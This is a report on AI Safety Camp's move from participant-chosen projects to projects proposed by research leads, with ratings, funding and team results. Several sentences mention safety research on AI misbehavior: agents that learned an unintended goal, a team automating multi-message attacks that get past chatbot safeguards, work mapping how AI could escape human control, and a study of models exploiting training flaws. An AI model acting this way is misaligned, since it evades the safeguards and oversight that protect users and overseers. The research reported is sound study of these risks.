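# AI Safety Camp's change to projects proposed by research leads

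## How the camp chose projects and formed teams before 2023

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time program in which newcomers to AI safety work in small teams on a project that now lasts about three months. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes. Linda Linsefors, a physicist who wanted company to do safety research with, started the camp in late 2017 with Remmelt Ellen, Tom McGrath, Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson. The first edition met in Gran Canaria in April 2018, and the camp has run online since 2020, apart from one retreat in 2022. Its participants are mostly students, early-career researchers and people hoping to switch from another field, and they learn by attempting a project, without teachers. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, an appeal to donors, the organizers stress that they support people outside the field's two hubs, London and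 the San Francisco Bay Area.

At the camp's first five editions, participants came up with the projects. Linsefors wrote in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* (2025) that the camp had never relied on mentors, meaning established researchers who advise a team, except at the sixth edition, AISC6, in 2022. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), which the organizers commissioned, opens by describing a program that connects people "to a research mentor", but that is wrong for most of the camp's history. Since the eighth edition, in 2023, projects have come from research leads, people outside the organizing team who propose a project, pick a team and work on the project themselves.

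### AISC1 to AISC5: people first, projects second

The founders published their plan in February 2018, in *AI Safety Research Camp*. Participants would propose projects before the program began. Advisors from AI safety organizations would then spend one or two sessions of several hours helping to turn the proposals into questions that a team of three to five could answer. The teams would work mostly on their own until the advisors returned at the end to comment on draft papers. The founders wanted advisors to be less involved than PhD supervisors, partly because experienced researchers had little time and partly to help newcomers become independent. They looked for tractable projects that were close to existing work and easy to divide among several people, and acknowledged that this favored incremental research. They also listed the choice of project as a possible point of failure.

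At AISC1, the organizers interviewed applicants and accepted them as individuals, on the condition that each then find a team. Participants noted which topics they wanted to work on, and after a series of calls, teams formed around the most popular ones. The teams prepared online for about six weeks, then spent ten days together in Gran Canaria.

This order made advisors hard to find. If the organizers wrote to senior researchers before the topics were settled, many would be the wrong people to ask. But busy researchers replied slowly, so answers might come too late if the organizers waited. The AISC1 teams ended up looking for advisors themselves.

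Later editions kept the basic sequence. The call for the fourth, *Apply for AI Safety Camp Toronto 2020*, invited early-career researchers and career changers to apply to the camp rather than to a particular project. As Linsefors describes AISC1 to AISC5, the organizers accepted people, everyone brainstormed project ideas together, and the organizers then grouped people into teams by the ideas they liked. She wrote that this was "kind of a mess." It was hard to coordinate well and sometimes produced teams whose members only superficially wanted the same thing.

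Linsefors helped organize AISC1 and then no other edition until AISC8, so for most of this period she was not running the process she criticizes. AI Safety Camp's list of outputs does include her as a member of a team at AISC2, held near Prague in October 2018. Feedback from other participants in that edition supports her criticism. Seven of the 21 respondents to AI Safety Camp's feedback forms rated the generation of research topics one or two out of five. One complained that many topics were just interesting areas, with no indication of what the group wanted to accomplish. This respondent had avoided some teams for that reason and wanted every team to formulate a research question before anyone joined it. Another had been on a team of people whose preferences had not matched anyone else's, and found it very difficult to work without a common topic. A third advised against teams in which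 nobody had proposed the topic.

Many respondents were still happy with the process, and the average ratings for other editions are better than the word "mess" suggests. The figures below come from AI Safety Camp's statistics by edition, with ratings out of five.

| Edition | Participants | Teams | Topic generation | Team formation | Mentors and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1, Gran Canaria, 2018 | 20 | 5 | 4.17 | 3.39 | not asked |
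| AISC2, near Prague, 2018 | 27 | 10 | 3.19 | 3.95 | not asked |
| AISC3, Madrid, 2019 | 28 | 9 | 3.92 | 4.27 | not asked |
| AISC4, online, 2020 | 24 | 6 | 4.11 | 3.83 | 3.72 |
| AISC5, online, 2021 | 22 | 6 | 4.06 | 4.22 | 3.58 |
| AISC6, online, 2022 | 45 | 13 | mentors chose | 4.37 | 4.11 |

The organizers' statistics give twelve teams for AISC5, but Ellen's summary of that edition, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2021), lists six. Those six teams include all 22 participants and one organizer, so twelve appears to be a mistake.

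Scores for choosing topics were lowest at AISC2 and recovered afterwards. But the scores come from participants who had a place in a team, and they would not have seen most of the work behind the matching. Linsefors was complaining partly as an organizer, about a process that took a lot of coordination even when participants were content with it.

The participants had also changed. Replying to an outsider's May 2022 essay, Charlie Steiner's *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Ellen recalled that the first camp drew people who already knew the field well enough to submit their own proposals. Later editions admitted people who had thought less about what to work on, but still relied on them to supply the ideas.

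Teams that had mentors got them late. According to Ellen, the organizers matched at most a few teams per edition with a fitting mentor. They mostly gave out a list of willing researchers, whom a team could contact after choosing its topic. Of the six AISC5 teams in Ellen's summary, only two list a research mentor. Michael Cohen advised a team that was trying to put into practice his theoretical design for a cautious learning agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Peter Vamplew advised another on AI systems that must balance several objectives.

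One of the edition's most noticed projects came from a team with no listed mentor. Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator, studied software agents trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the team moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They had learned a goal that happened to coincide with the intended one during training. The work became a paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

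### Steiner's interviews

Steiner, an independent researcher with a physics PhD, interviewed some of the camp's participants and mentors in early 2022 to find out what the camp was good for. The essay does not give the number of interviewees. None were from AISC6, which was then under way, and Steiner did not get to speak with the organizers. The essay is best read as an attentive outsider's impressions of the older format.

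Before the interviews, Steiner guessed that 35% of the camp's value came from signalling (giving people something to show future employers), 25% from the research itself and 15% from learning. Afterwards, Steiner's guess was 35% from testing whether the work suited participants, 30% from signalling and 15% from research. Participants had liked their projects, but they had little time and had not been as ambitious as possible, and what they valued was often what they had learned about themselves. Ellen replied that the new percentages matched his impressions of AISC1 to AISC5. Linsefors, who found the essay only after AISC9, wrote that it fitted her view of the camp very well.

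Mentoring mattered less than Steiner had expected. Most mentors did not put in many hours, which Steiner thought understandable, so the participants made the decisions. The typical mentor was "an occasional shoulder angel" who also proofread the final report. The participants did not need much teaching either. Many had solid machine learning skills and had already spent a year or more thinking about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. They liked working in a group, with some extra structure, on a project that excited them.

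This evidence comes from mentors who arrived after a team had picked its topic and then gave it little time, so it is much weaker evidence of what a committed mentor could add. Steiner saw arguments for and against closer supervision. It might raise a project's output, but good work would then reveal less about the participants' own ability. Mentors' ideas might also be just as hard to fit into a fixed number of weeks, and a mentor and a team might achieve as much by working on separate topics.

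Steiner knew that the projects in the edition then running came from the mentors, and suspected that the organizers wanted to help people who had picked bad projects and got into trouble. Steiner thought the topics would probably improve, but was unsure whether that would outweigh the effect on how engaged the mentors and teams felt.

### AISC6: mentors choose the problems

Adam Shimi, one of the organizers, announced the new arrangement in November 2021 in *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open*. Shimi offered applicants open problems "proposed and supervised by mentors", among them the alignment researchers John Wentworth, Beth Barnes, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Kokotajlo. The call was aimed at people who were convinced that AI safety mattered but did not yet trust themselves to choose a research question, as the older format had required.

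The order was now reversed, with mentors supplying the problems, the camp listing them on its website, and applicants picking the ones they wanted to work on. The workload was an hour on a normal weekday and seven on a weekend sprint day, from January to early June 2022. The camp's statistics record 229 applicants, up from 39 a year earlier, so the jump in applications came a year before the switch to research leads. The organizers interviewed 81 applicants and accepted 49, of whom 45 took part.

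A few weeks before the edition ended, Ellen replied to Steiner with some early results. About three mentors were a little negative about mentoring a team, and about three others were somewhat to very positive. The teams' progress was mixed, and at least half had ended up exploring angles their mentors had not planned for. Perhaps two participants would continue working with their mentor after the camp.

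Six opinions are few for an edition with 13 teams. The teams' moves away from their mentors' plans are more informative because they bear on Steiner's question. If the reason for letting mentors choose projects is their better judgment, some of that benefit is lost when a team changes direction, and the mentor ends up supervising work they did not propose. The changes may equally have been good research practice, if teams dropped an approach once they understood the problem. Ellen did not say which explanation applied.

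Participants were more pleased than the mentors. Their average rating for mentors and feedback rose from 3.58 at AISC5 to 4.11, the highest of the three editions in which participants were asked. Their satisfaction with the camp as a whole stayed at 4.16. The comparison is rough because only 19 of the 45 participants filled in the final form, whereas nearly everyone had done so the year before. Still, the ratings suggest that mentors who had their own interest in the problem helped teams more than mentors from a list.

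Some of the mentors' problems attracted people the camp would not otherwise have reached. A 61-year-old writer joined a project based on Kokotajlo's idea for a tabletop role-playing game about alignment. He commented under Steiner's essay that he had come mainly to learn and make contacts, had done both, and hoped to use his books to warn people outside the field. Barnes mentored a more conventional project, a survey by Marius Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe that led to a workshop paper at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference.

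Ellen accepted Steiner's point that, within the five months of an edition, a mentor and team might produce no more together than apart. He thought mentors' involvement was somewhat more likely than not to raise total output in the longer run, at least for work within established lines of research. But he also expected that a team with more guidance from mentors would be less likely to come up with something that changed the direction of the field.

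### AISC7: a small retreat by invitation

Ellen's plan for the autumn of 2022 moved away from mentors again. Some past participants and reviewers with experience facilitating research would run about six in-person "research spaces" over roughly two months, and invite independent researchers to investigate an underexplored area with them. He saw this as closer to a research lab than to the earlier camps.

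According to the camp's statistics, AISC7 met near Prague from 9 to 18 October 2022, by invitation only, with three spaces, about half the number planned. Eleven people came and a twelfth worked remotely. The edition cost around $2,000 per participant, compared with $67 in running costs for AISC6. The organizers did not pay the stipends they had promised, because of the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose money had funded some of the camp's grants. They gathered comments only in person and sent out no feedback form, so AISC7 has no ratings to compare with those of other editions.

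The best-documented work from the retreat is Forrest Landry's argument that artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a person) cannot be made safe. Ellen had wanted the spaces for unorthodox topics like this one. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* (2025), the organizers list two grants to the project from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, of $170,000 and $135,000.

At AISC7, as at AISC8, someone who need not be an established researcher took charge of a topic and brought in collaborators. But the AISC7 organizers chose these people from among those they already knew, whereas AISC8 invited outsiders to propose projects. Linsefors attributes the research lead format to the trouble with forming teams at AISC1 through AISC5 and does not mention the AISC7 retreat. Ellen and Kristi Uustalu organized both AISC7 and AISC8, so some of the idea may have carried over with them. They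 had little time to learn from the retreat, which ended eleven weeks before AISC8 began on 4 January 2023.

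## The research-lead format and the organizers' reasons for it

Since AISC8, each project has needed a research lead and a written plan before anyone could join. The organizers renamed the role "project lead" for AISC11.

### From proposal to finished project

Domenic Rosati's project at AISC9, in 2024, looked for ways to modify a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, so that it would resist later attempts to make it behave badly. Like every other project in that edition, it had to go through the steps that Linsefors and Ellen set out in *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp* (2023).

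Research leads needed some research experience. A year of a PhD, an internship at an AI safety organization, or an earlier research program in the field was enough. Rosati's time as a team member at AISC8 counted. The organizers would also consider other research experience. Applicants' project ideas did not have to be original, but applicants had to understand them and credit the source.

Applicants had until 6 October 2023 to send in a draft, which did not have to be a complete research plan. AI Safety Camp's template for the following edition gives a good idea of what the organizers wanted. Applicants write a summary of 50 to 200 words, then a longer account of how success would reduce the risk from AI, what assumptions this depends on, what the first step is and what the team will do if something goes wrong. They describe the most and least ambitious versions of the project and name a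 concrete output, such as a paper or a web tool. They also list the skills they need in a team, normally of three to five people including themselves. In a separate part, they describe how the project could make the world worse, rather than merely fail.

Everyone who applied on time got at least one call with an organizer and written comments on their draft. Late applicants had five more days but no guarantee of help. The organizers also asked former research leads and a few other people they trusted to comment on proposals. One AISC9 applicant published a recording of their call with Ellen as *FEEDBACK*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety. They discussed a draft about how machine learning affects the risk of engineered pandemics.

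Applicants then had until 3 November to revise, and the organizers judged only the revised version. They had four criteria:

- **Theory of change:** how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded.
- **Plan:** whether it was well thought out, and whether a remote team could carry it out in three months.
- **Downside risk:** above all, whether the work would advance AI capabilities more than safety.
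- **The lead:** whether this person had the skills, commitment and time to follow through.

The camp published the accepted plans on its website in November. In *AI Safety Camp 2024* (2023), the call for team members, the organizers listed 29 projects and told applicants to write their applications with the lead of their favorite project in mind. Some projects needed mathematicians or programmers, and others called for lawyers, photographers or people who knew marketing. The leads read the applications, interviewed applicants in December and had until 22 December to choose their teams.

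Work began with an opening weekend on 13 January 2024 and ended with presentations in late April. Teams met weekly, and each member worked at least five hours a week. The lead kept track of milestones, decided what to do when the plan failed, and otherwise did the same work as everyone else. A team coordinator, who could be the same person, scheduled the meetings and checked on people's progress. The first deadline for leads was 14 weeks before the opening weekend, so planning and recruiting took almost as long as the project itself.

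### Changes from AISC8 to AISC11

The basic sequence has stayed the same, but the organizers have adjusted the workload and handed more of the selection to the leads. AISC8 opened to team applicants at the start of January 2023, and its teams began work in March.

| Edition | Planned dates | Minimum hours a week | First to read team applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC8 | 4 March to 18 June 2023 | 10 | organizers |
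| AISC9 | 13 January to 28 April 2024 | 5 | research leads |
| AISC10 | 11 January to 27 April 2025 | 10 for leads | research leads |
| AISC11 | 10 January to 27 April 2026 | 10 | project leads |

At AISC8 the organizers filtered the applications before the leads interviewed people and picked their teams. From AISC9 on, leads read the applications themselves, and in that edition the organizers offered to step in only if a project received an overwhelming number. *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023* (2023) promised applicants "an experienced research lead", but the corresponding call a year later dropped the word "experienced". The AISC8 leads included Ellen and Linsefors themselves, and Jacob Pfau, who had worked on the coin experiment at AISC5.

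AISC9 allowed one person to lead two projects, though the organizers advised against it. Since AISC10, leads have been limited to one project and have had to commit at least ten hours a week.

For AISC11, the organizers set a separate entry bar for projects aimed at stopping harmful AI development, since research experience is weak evidence that someone can run a campaign. Leads of these projects needed to have overseen similar work or have a solid plan for recruiting people who had. For example, someone who wanted to help tech workers bargain collectively needed experience doing that. Applicants to teams could now also fill in one generic form for all 27 public projects, according to AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*.

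### Why the organizers adopted the format

In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors calls the format a solution to a practical problem the early camps had in sorting accepted participants into teams. Anyone online can read a research lead's published plan and see what joining would involve. The project therefore has a clear direction from the start, and the people who apply want to work on it.

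Even with a clear start, teams did not always stick to their plans. The AISC8 installment of *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* collects reports from the fourteen teams. Jeremy Gillen's team meant to study variations on an algorithm designed to keep an AI system from pursuing its goal to extremes, but spent most of its time on the philosophy of agents. Paul Bricman's team tried to train a language model by rewarding it for winning debates against itself, and found fundamental problems with the idea. Koen Holtman's team kept closer to its purpose of drafting text for the safety standards that support the European Union's AI Act. Holtman was on the committee writing those standards. Research often changes direction for good reasons, and at least half the AISC6 teams had also departed from their mentors' plans. The published plan is therefore better seen as a way to gather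 people with a common interest than as a forecast of what they will do.

The organizers also wanted to spend less time on team applications, which they told donors in December 2023 had been the most time-consuming part of running the camp. Reviewers often could not tell whether an applicant suited a project that required specific skills, but a lead usually knew who would be good to work with for three months. The organizers therefore started helping leads prepare questions and conduct their own interviews. Linsefors says this change and the simpler way of forming teams allowed the camp to grow a lot.

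Neither reason explains why the leads should not be established researchers. People at AISC6 also applied to work on problems that someone had already chosen, and the organizers could have asked the mentors to do the interviews. The argument against going back to mentors is that there are too few of them. In the same appeal to donors, the organizers wrote that they were looking for thoughtful people who might one day become well-known researchers, rather than competing with other programs for scarce mentor time.

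People with a project idea may become research leads because they want collaborators and don't know how to find them. A joint list of projects attracts far more attention than one project could. In *Projects I would like to see possibly at AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors describes the camp as "primarily a structure to help people find collaborators". She reports that the quality of the applicants has impressed many leads. The camp had less to offer busy senior researchers, and the mentors at AISC6 had been divided about whether they liked the experience.

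The last reason is that the format leaves room for unusual ideas. Linsefors thinks there is a significant chance that nobody has yet thought of the solution to alignment. In her view, the only way to explore is to let people follow their own ideas, without a senior group deciding which are worth pursuing. The organizers told donors that they look for "epistemically diverse bets", meaning projects that rest on different and often conflicting beliefs about AI. But this argument applies mainly to the leads, because most participants join a team to work on someone else's idea, as they would have under a mentor.

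### Leading a project and mentoring a team

Most leads are not established researchers, which raises the concern that inexperienced people are leading other inexperienced people. Linsefors has responded by distinguishing research leads from mentors. A mentor is supposed to help people develop as researchers in general. A research lead has to suggest a project, write a plan and see it through, which she considers much easier. Leads may also offer mentorship, but she treats it as a bonus. The lead is not always the most senior person on the team.

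She argues that two requirements make up for much of the missing experience. The first is a written plan, which organizers help improve before anyone else depends on it. The second is that leads take an active part in the work, which takes more of their time than advising would but means they are present when a problem comes up.

Linsefors also thinks mentors matter less in AI safety than in a mature field such as physics, because senior researchers have less know-how to pass on. She writes that a mentor "definitely speeds things up" but cannot be necessary, or the field would never have started. Her argument shows that newcomers can make progress without a mentor, but not how much they lose by working without one. The founders of a field may also be better than most at working without guidance.

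How well the two requirements replace a mentor depends on what the mentor would have done. The camp's founders wanted advisors to sharpen proposals at the start and comment on drafts at the end. The new format handles proposals well, because every lead who applies on time gets a call and comments. The organizers have claimed that they can give useful feedback in almost every area of AI safety research. That is a wide range for two or three people to cover, although they also call on outside reviewers.

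Day-to-day guidance has probably improved too. A lead who works ten hours a week on the project can notice that a teammate is stuck much sooner than the occasional mentors of the early camps could. But this depends on the lead being available. At AISC8, Nicholas Kees Dupuis led eleven people who were exploring new ways to work with language models. Dupuis fell ill right at the start and often had to put other commitments first. According to the team's report, the participants "went above and beyond" and made progress on six projects, with regular advice from an outside collaborator who was very experienced with prompting. By the report's own account, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote most of this summary, so the praise is weak evidence. Still, the team did carry on, with help from a collaborator whom the format did not require it to find.

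Nobody has clearly taken over the founders' second task, expert criticism of the results. The organizers told prospective AISC9 leads that the project was "totally in your hands" and that the organizers were "just there at the start". In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), Ellen described an even less involved role if money ran short, in which they would get the leads started over two and a half months and "leave the rest to them". Teams present their work to other participants at the end, but this is a poor substitute for having a specialist read a draft. A team whose lead has misunderstood the earlier research could work for three months without anyone pointing it out, unless a teammate knows better or the team finds its own advisor. Several AISC8 teams did bring in outside collaborators. Linsefors has acknowledged that the organizers could do more to help leads improve their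 projects with enough staff.

An established mentor can also recommend a promising participant to colleagues and employers. A lead who is a year into a PhD can describe a teammate's work in detail, but their recommendation will usually carry less weight.

### Two streams and a light filter

The organizers disagree about whether anyone can make advanced AI safe, so for AISC9 they divided the proposals into two streams. Ellen, who believes nobody can keep artificial general intelligence under control, took projects to restrict AI development, and Linsefors took the rest. Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible but will need more time, so she was glad to have Ellen's projects in the camp as long as their side effects were not too harmful.

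Each organizer could accept projects without the other's approval. Linsefors said that Ellen had so far not accepted any project she would have rejected. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* names the streams "Stop/Pause AI" and "Conceptual and Technical AI Safety Research". Ellen still runs the first. Robert Kralisch, who led a project at AISC8 and joined the organizers for AISC10, took over the second when Linsefors stepped back to become an advisor.

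Linsefors described her policy as "lets try everything". She accepted a project if it had a reasonable plan, if its downside risk was not too large, and if it could reduce the danger from AI under some reasonable and consistent set of assumptions, whether or not she shared them. She filtered hard only for whether the lead had thought about AI risk and could explain why the plan might make a difference, and she discussed this with every lead in her stream.

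She has also considered the objection that filtering projects by little more than "seems worth a try" could waste participants' time. She answers that participants are adults. The camp requires each plan to contain enough information for them to judge it, and they can choose another project or none. Applicants therefore do part of the filtering. This works less well for newcomers, who may not recognize a weak theory of change, than for people who already know the subject.

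For AISC9 the organizers rejected a third of the proposals in Ellen's stream and a fifth of those in Linsefors's. The published list had four projects in Ellen's stream and 25 in Linsefors's, so Ellen probably turned down about two proposals and Linsefors about six. These numbers are too small to show much about which organizer was stricter. The rates also leave out the effect of feedback, since applicants could fix faults in a draft before the decision. The organizers were still not satisfied with the rates. They were working as volunteers at the time and told donors that they had settled for good enough. They listed not being selective enough as one way the camp might fail, and they wanted more time to question leads about their assumptions.

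### What the organizers say it cost

Participants no longer come up with projects together, which Linsefors considers a loss, but one worth accepting. Choosing a question is a large part of research, and everyone got some practice at it in the first five camps. Now the leads get most of that practice, with help from an organizer, while their teammates learn to carry out a plan. A team member can still propose a project the next year, as Rosati did.

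Some leads have tried to keep the older way of working inside their own teams by offering loosely specified projects and letting team members help decide what to do, despite Linsefors's explicit warnings. One AISC11 project, for example, aimed to give consumers more leverage over AI companies. Its initial plan was to test a new kind of company scorecard, but according to the listing, participants would negotiate the actual plan and needed to be able to adapt to "an ambiguous project". Such a team could run into the early camps' trouble with mismatched aims, although its members have at least all chosen the same general topic. Linsefors would like to see more such projects, but thinks they are harder to run and would demand more of their leads.

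The format also shifted the organizers' work from assessing every team applicant to giving individual feedback on every proposal. When AISC9 ended, Linsefors called this feedback very staff-intensive and "the biggest bottleneck in our system", and asked for volunteers who could comment on proposals in particular research areas. The number of projects therefore still depends on the number of organizers. In planning AISC11, the organizers expected to host 25 projects with two organizers and 35 with a third, who would help Kralisch evaluate technical proposals. In early 2026, Ellen told donors in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* that the organizers intended to evaluate the assumptions behind proposals more rigorously. This would make the bottleneck worse, and Ellen said they would look for an additional organizer if they raised enough money.

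## Growth and results since the change

Although feedback on proposals was a bottleneck, the camp grew quickly for two editions after AISC8 and then leveled off.

| Edition | Projects | Team applications | Participants | Organizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC8, 2023 | 14 | 219 | 52 named team members, plus leads | 3 |
| AISC9, 2024 | 29 listed, 26 running in January | 222 | 130 in January, 159 at the end | 2 |
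| AISC10, 2025 | 32 | 405 or 420 | 192, plus leads | 3 |
| AISC11, 2026 | 29 accepted, 27 listed publicly | – | – | 2 |

The participant figures are hard to compare because some leave out the research leads. A commenter under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* counted 52 participants at AISC8. The twelve team summaries that the camp published also list 52 team members, or 64 people with the leads included, but two of the fourteen teams have no summary. In December 2023 the organizers told donors that 251 people had taken part in eight editions. Subtracting the participants in the first seven leaves 73 or 74 for AISC8, which is consistent with the summaries if the two missing teams had nine or ten people between them.

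The organizers reported 130 participants for AISC9 in January 2024, but Linsefors gave the total as 159 when the edition ended. It seems unlikely that 29 people joined halfway through a three-month project. The later figure may also count one lead for each of the 29 projects on the published list, although only 26 projects were running in January.

Two organizers gave different figures for AISC10 applications. Linsefors wrote in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* that the leads had accepted 192 of 420 applicants. Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, reported 405 applications for 32 projects, increases of 65% and 19%. Those percentages imply about 245 applications and 27 projects the year before, slightly more than the organizers had reported at the time. Late applications might explain some of this, and the differences are too small to affect the overall trend.

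### Where the growth came from

The number of applications to join a team hardly changed at first, with 229 in 2022, 219 in 2023 and 222 in 2024, but the share of applicants who got in rose. About a fifth took part in AISC6 and about a quarter in AISC8. At AISC9 the share was roughly 47% if the January figure of 130 includes the leads, and 59% if it does not. AISC9 therefore grew by accepting people whom earlier editions would probably have turned away.

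The research-lead format made this growth possible because the number of places no longer depended on how many mentors the camp could find or how many applicants the organizers could interview. At AISC6's ratio of 81 interviews to 45 places, filling the 192 places at AISC10 would have required about 350 interviews, a heavy load for three people who also review proposals.

AISC10, by contrast, grew because far more people applied. The leads accepted about 46% of applicants, no larger a share than the year before. Ellen mentioned rising demand for both technical projects and projects to stop or pause AI. The longer list of projects may also have attracted some applicants.

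Teams became larger too. The AISC8 summaries list a little over four team members per lead, and AISC10 accepted six per project. In their template, the organizers suggested teams of three to five, including the lead, but *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) lists 23 people on Valentin Slepukhin's project, which studied how AI models process numerical data. Large teams let the camp accept more people without reviewing more proposals, but they give the lead more people to coordinate. When AISC10 opened to team members, two of its projects on stopping or pausing AI still needed a lead.

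The number of projects then fell slightly at AISC11. According to AI Safety Camp, Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 research proposals. This meant that 39% were turned down, compared with a fifth in Linsefors's stream at AISC9. The stream that Linsefors used to run had therefore become smaller and more selective. The number of projects in Ellen's stream doubled to ten, so most of the recent growth was in work to restrict AI.

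### Running the camp on very little money

The camp expanded while it was short of money. After FTX collapsed, the organizers froze $255,000 in case they had to return money from the exchange. In *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*, they told AISC8 applicants that they could not promise stipends because a confirmed grant had fallen through. In June 2023 they froze a year's salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator had to leave. Ellen and Linsefors decided to run AISC9 as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it was earmarked for participants' stipends.

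AISC9 was the largest edition so far and the one with the fewest staff, but it was cheap partly because nobody was paying the organizers. Their budgets for a future online edition give a better idea of the cost. The cheap version would cost $58,000, almost all of it to pay two organizers for four months. It included no stipends, no support for teams once they had started, and no time to evaluate the program. The normal version would cost $313,000 and pay three organizers for six months. More than half of the money would go to stipends of $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member.

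By late January 2024 the organizers had received €5,000 from one donor and offers of $7,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. The offers would lapse unless the total reached $28,000. Ellen later reported that the campaign had raised $65,500 on Manifund for AISC10, with another $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That was enough for the cheap version, with some money left for stipends.

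For AISC11, the organizers told donors what each level of funding would pay for:

| Raised | What the organizers would do |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | Support ten projects without running a full edition |
| $40,000 | Run AISC11 with two organizers and 25 projects |
| $70,000 | Hire a third organizer and host 35 projects |
| $300,000 | Pay stipends and host 40 projects |

The campaign raised $45,115. With about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, Ellen and Kralisch would each receive $30,500 at the second funding level. They took on 29 projects, four more than they had committed to at that level. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later offered to match up to $110,000 in donations, and Ellen reported in early 2026 that up to $90,000 of this was still available. The organizers now put the basic cost of AISC12 at up to $126,000, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing.

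Two people can therefore get nearly 30 projects started, largely because the format has research leads recruit and manage the teams. It is less clear whether two people can run the camp well. Linsefors has described the camp at its current size as a three-person job. When AISC9 ended, she wrote that she and Ellen had shown they could do it alone "if necessary". Low pay also makes it harder to keep organizers.

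*Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising*, an essay on the Field Building Blog, describes the camp as a project that "almost everyone loves" but is underfunded. This is partly due to a general shortage of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund told the organizers that it had about 100 projects to consider. Some funders also had doubts about the camp's projects and about Ellen.

### What the teams produced

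In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors expects the projects' results to be a smaller benefit than what participants learn and the collaborators they find, because three months of part-time work is short and a new team needs some of that time to get organized. The reported project results come mostly from the teams' own summaries, and the career stories come mostly from people supporting a fundraiser.

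AI Standards Lab, the clearest success since the change, began as Holtman's AISC8 project on the EU's AI Act. The team took ideas from research on AI risk and rewrote them in the format of European technical standards, so that Holtman and other committee members could propose the text directly. Most of it covered risk management for general-purpose AI models. The team opened a second phase to new contributors, and the project became an organization.

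One team member, Ariel Gil, went on to work there. In a comment that Ellen quotes, Gil guessed that without the camp project, Gil would have entered the field full-time at least a year later and the nearly finished standards would be "a lot weaker". Gil is not a neutral judge of the standards, but the funding suggests that others also valued the work. The project received four follow-on grants worth $594,000, including $200,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. That is 43% of the follow-on grant money Ellen lists for AISC1 through AISC9. The other AISC8 and AISC9 projects on the list received $10,000 each.

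The new format's record with funders therefore depends almost entirely on one team. Holtman was also an unusual lead, with a seat on the committee the team wanted to influence. The project is good evidence that an open call can attract someone with expertise and a specific use for volunteers, but weaker evidence about projects led by people who are still new to the field.

Another AISC8 team, whose lead fell ill, worked on new ways to use language models and produced several small tools and experiments. One tool simulated the comments a draft might get on a forum for alignment researchers. Another prompted users with questions to help them think through their notes. The team also tried to steer a large model by combining its output with that of a smaller, specially trained one. One member, Kanad Chakrabarti, wrote two essays about writing with AI and returned for the next two editions.

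Karl von Wendt took part in AISC6 and led a team at AISC8. His team mapped ways AI could escape human control and turned two of them into stories, one of which they also made into a video.

Linsefors and Ellen each led one of the fourteen AISC8 projects, so only twelve tested whether people outside the organizing team could lead. Linsefors's team reviewed research on how the brain represents values, and Ellen's worked on arguments that nobody can control artificial general intelligence.

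**AISC9.** Rosati's team developed a method called representation noising, which disrupts the internal information that a language model would need for harmful tasks. The organizers list the resulting paper among the camp's main publications. Alice Rigg's team worked on neural networks designed to be easier to understand. They replaced a standard component with one that is easier to analyze mathematically because it multiplies two simple functions of its input.

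The team on a smaller project designed a way for AI developers to disclose copyrighted training data under the AI Act. Marcel Mir, who joined straight after a law degree, commented under Ellen's appeal that the team had submitted its proposal to a consultation by the EU's AI Office. Mir credited the camp for a way into AI governance. Mir was about to start a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels and proposed a project for AISC10.

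Tristan Williams, who led another AISC9 project, probably had too little experience to lead one at SPAR, a similar program that relies on mentors. Two of Williams's teammates moved into AI safety work afterwards, and at least one said the project was a significant part of the reason. Williams had "no idea" what they would have done otherwise.

Some AISC10 teams delivered roughly what they had proposed. According to *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, Diogo Cruz's team automated attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards over several messages. These attempts worked better than single-message ones, even on the best models the team tested. Campaigners from another team handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months and talked to thousands of people.

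Other teams, like some at AISC8, did work that differed greatly from their plans. Sohaib Imran, a team member at AISC8, proposed to test whether language models learn to exploit flaws in their training after reading descriptions of them. The team instead measured how consistently models revise their beliefs in light of new evidence, and found that larger models were more consistent. Rigg planned to build on the AISC9 work, but the team reported mainly on whether language models plan ahead and on the errors of a popular interpretability tool.

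Abram Demski, an established researcher on the theory of agents, led a team in a way that resembled mentoring. Demski gave a talk most weeks and usually also met each of the four team members individually. Two became coauthors of Demski's paper.

Erik Leklem was on an AISC11 team studying how to build mass movements for responsible AI. Leklem wrote under Ellen's appeal for AISC12 that the camp had been a big part of deciding to leave a career in the US government and work on AI safety. Leklem was still in the program at the time, so the career change was planned but not complete.

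### Arb Research's estimate

Individual stories cannot show how many participants would have entered AI safety anyway. Arb Research tried to estimate this in January 2024, in the assessment the organizers had commissioned. Its main estimate was that the camp produces one additional AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it spends.

Arb looked up the publications of 101 participants from AISC4 to AISC6. (The camp itself reports 91 participants for those editions.) Not counting camp projects and their follow-ups, 21 had published something on AI or AI safety after the camp but nothing before. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

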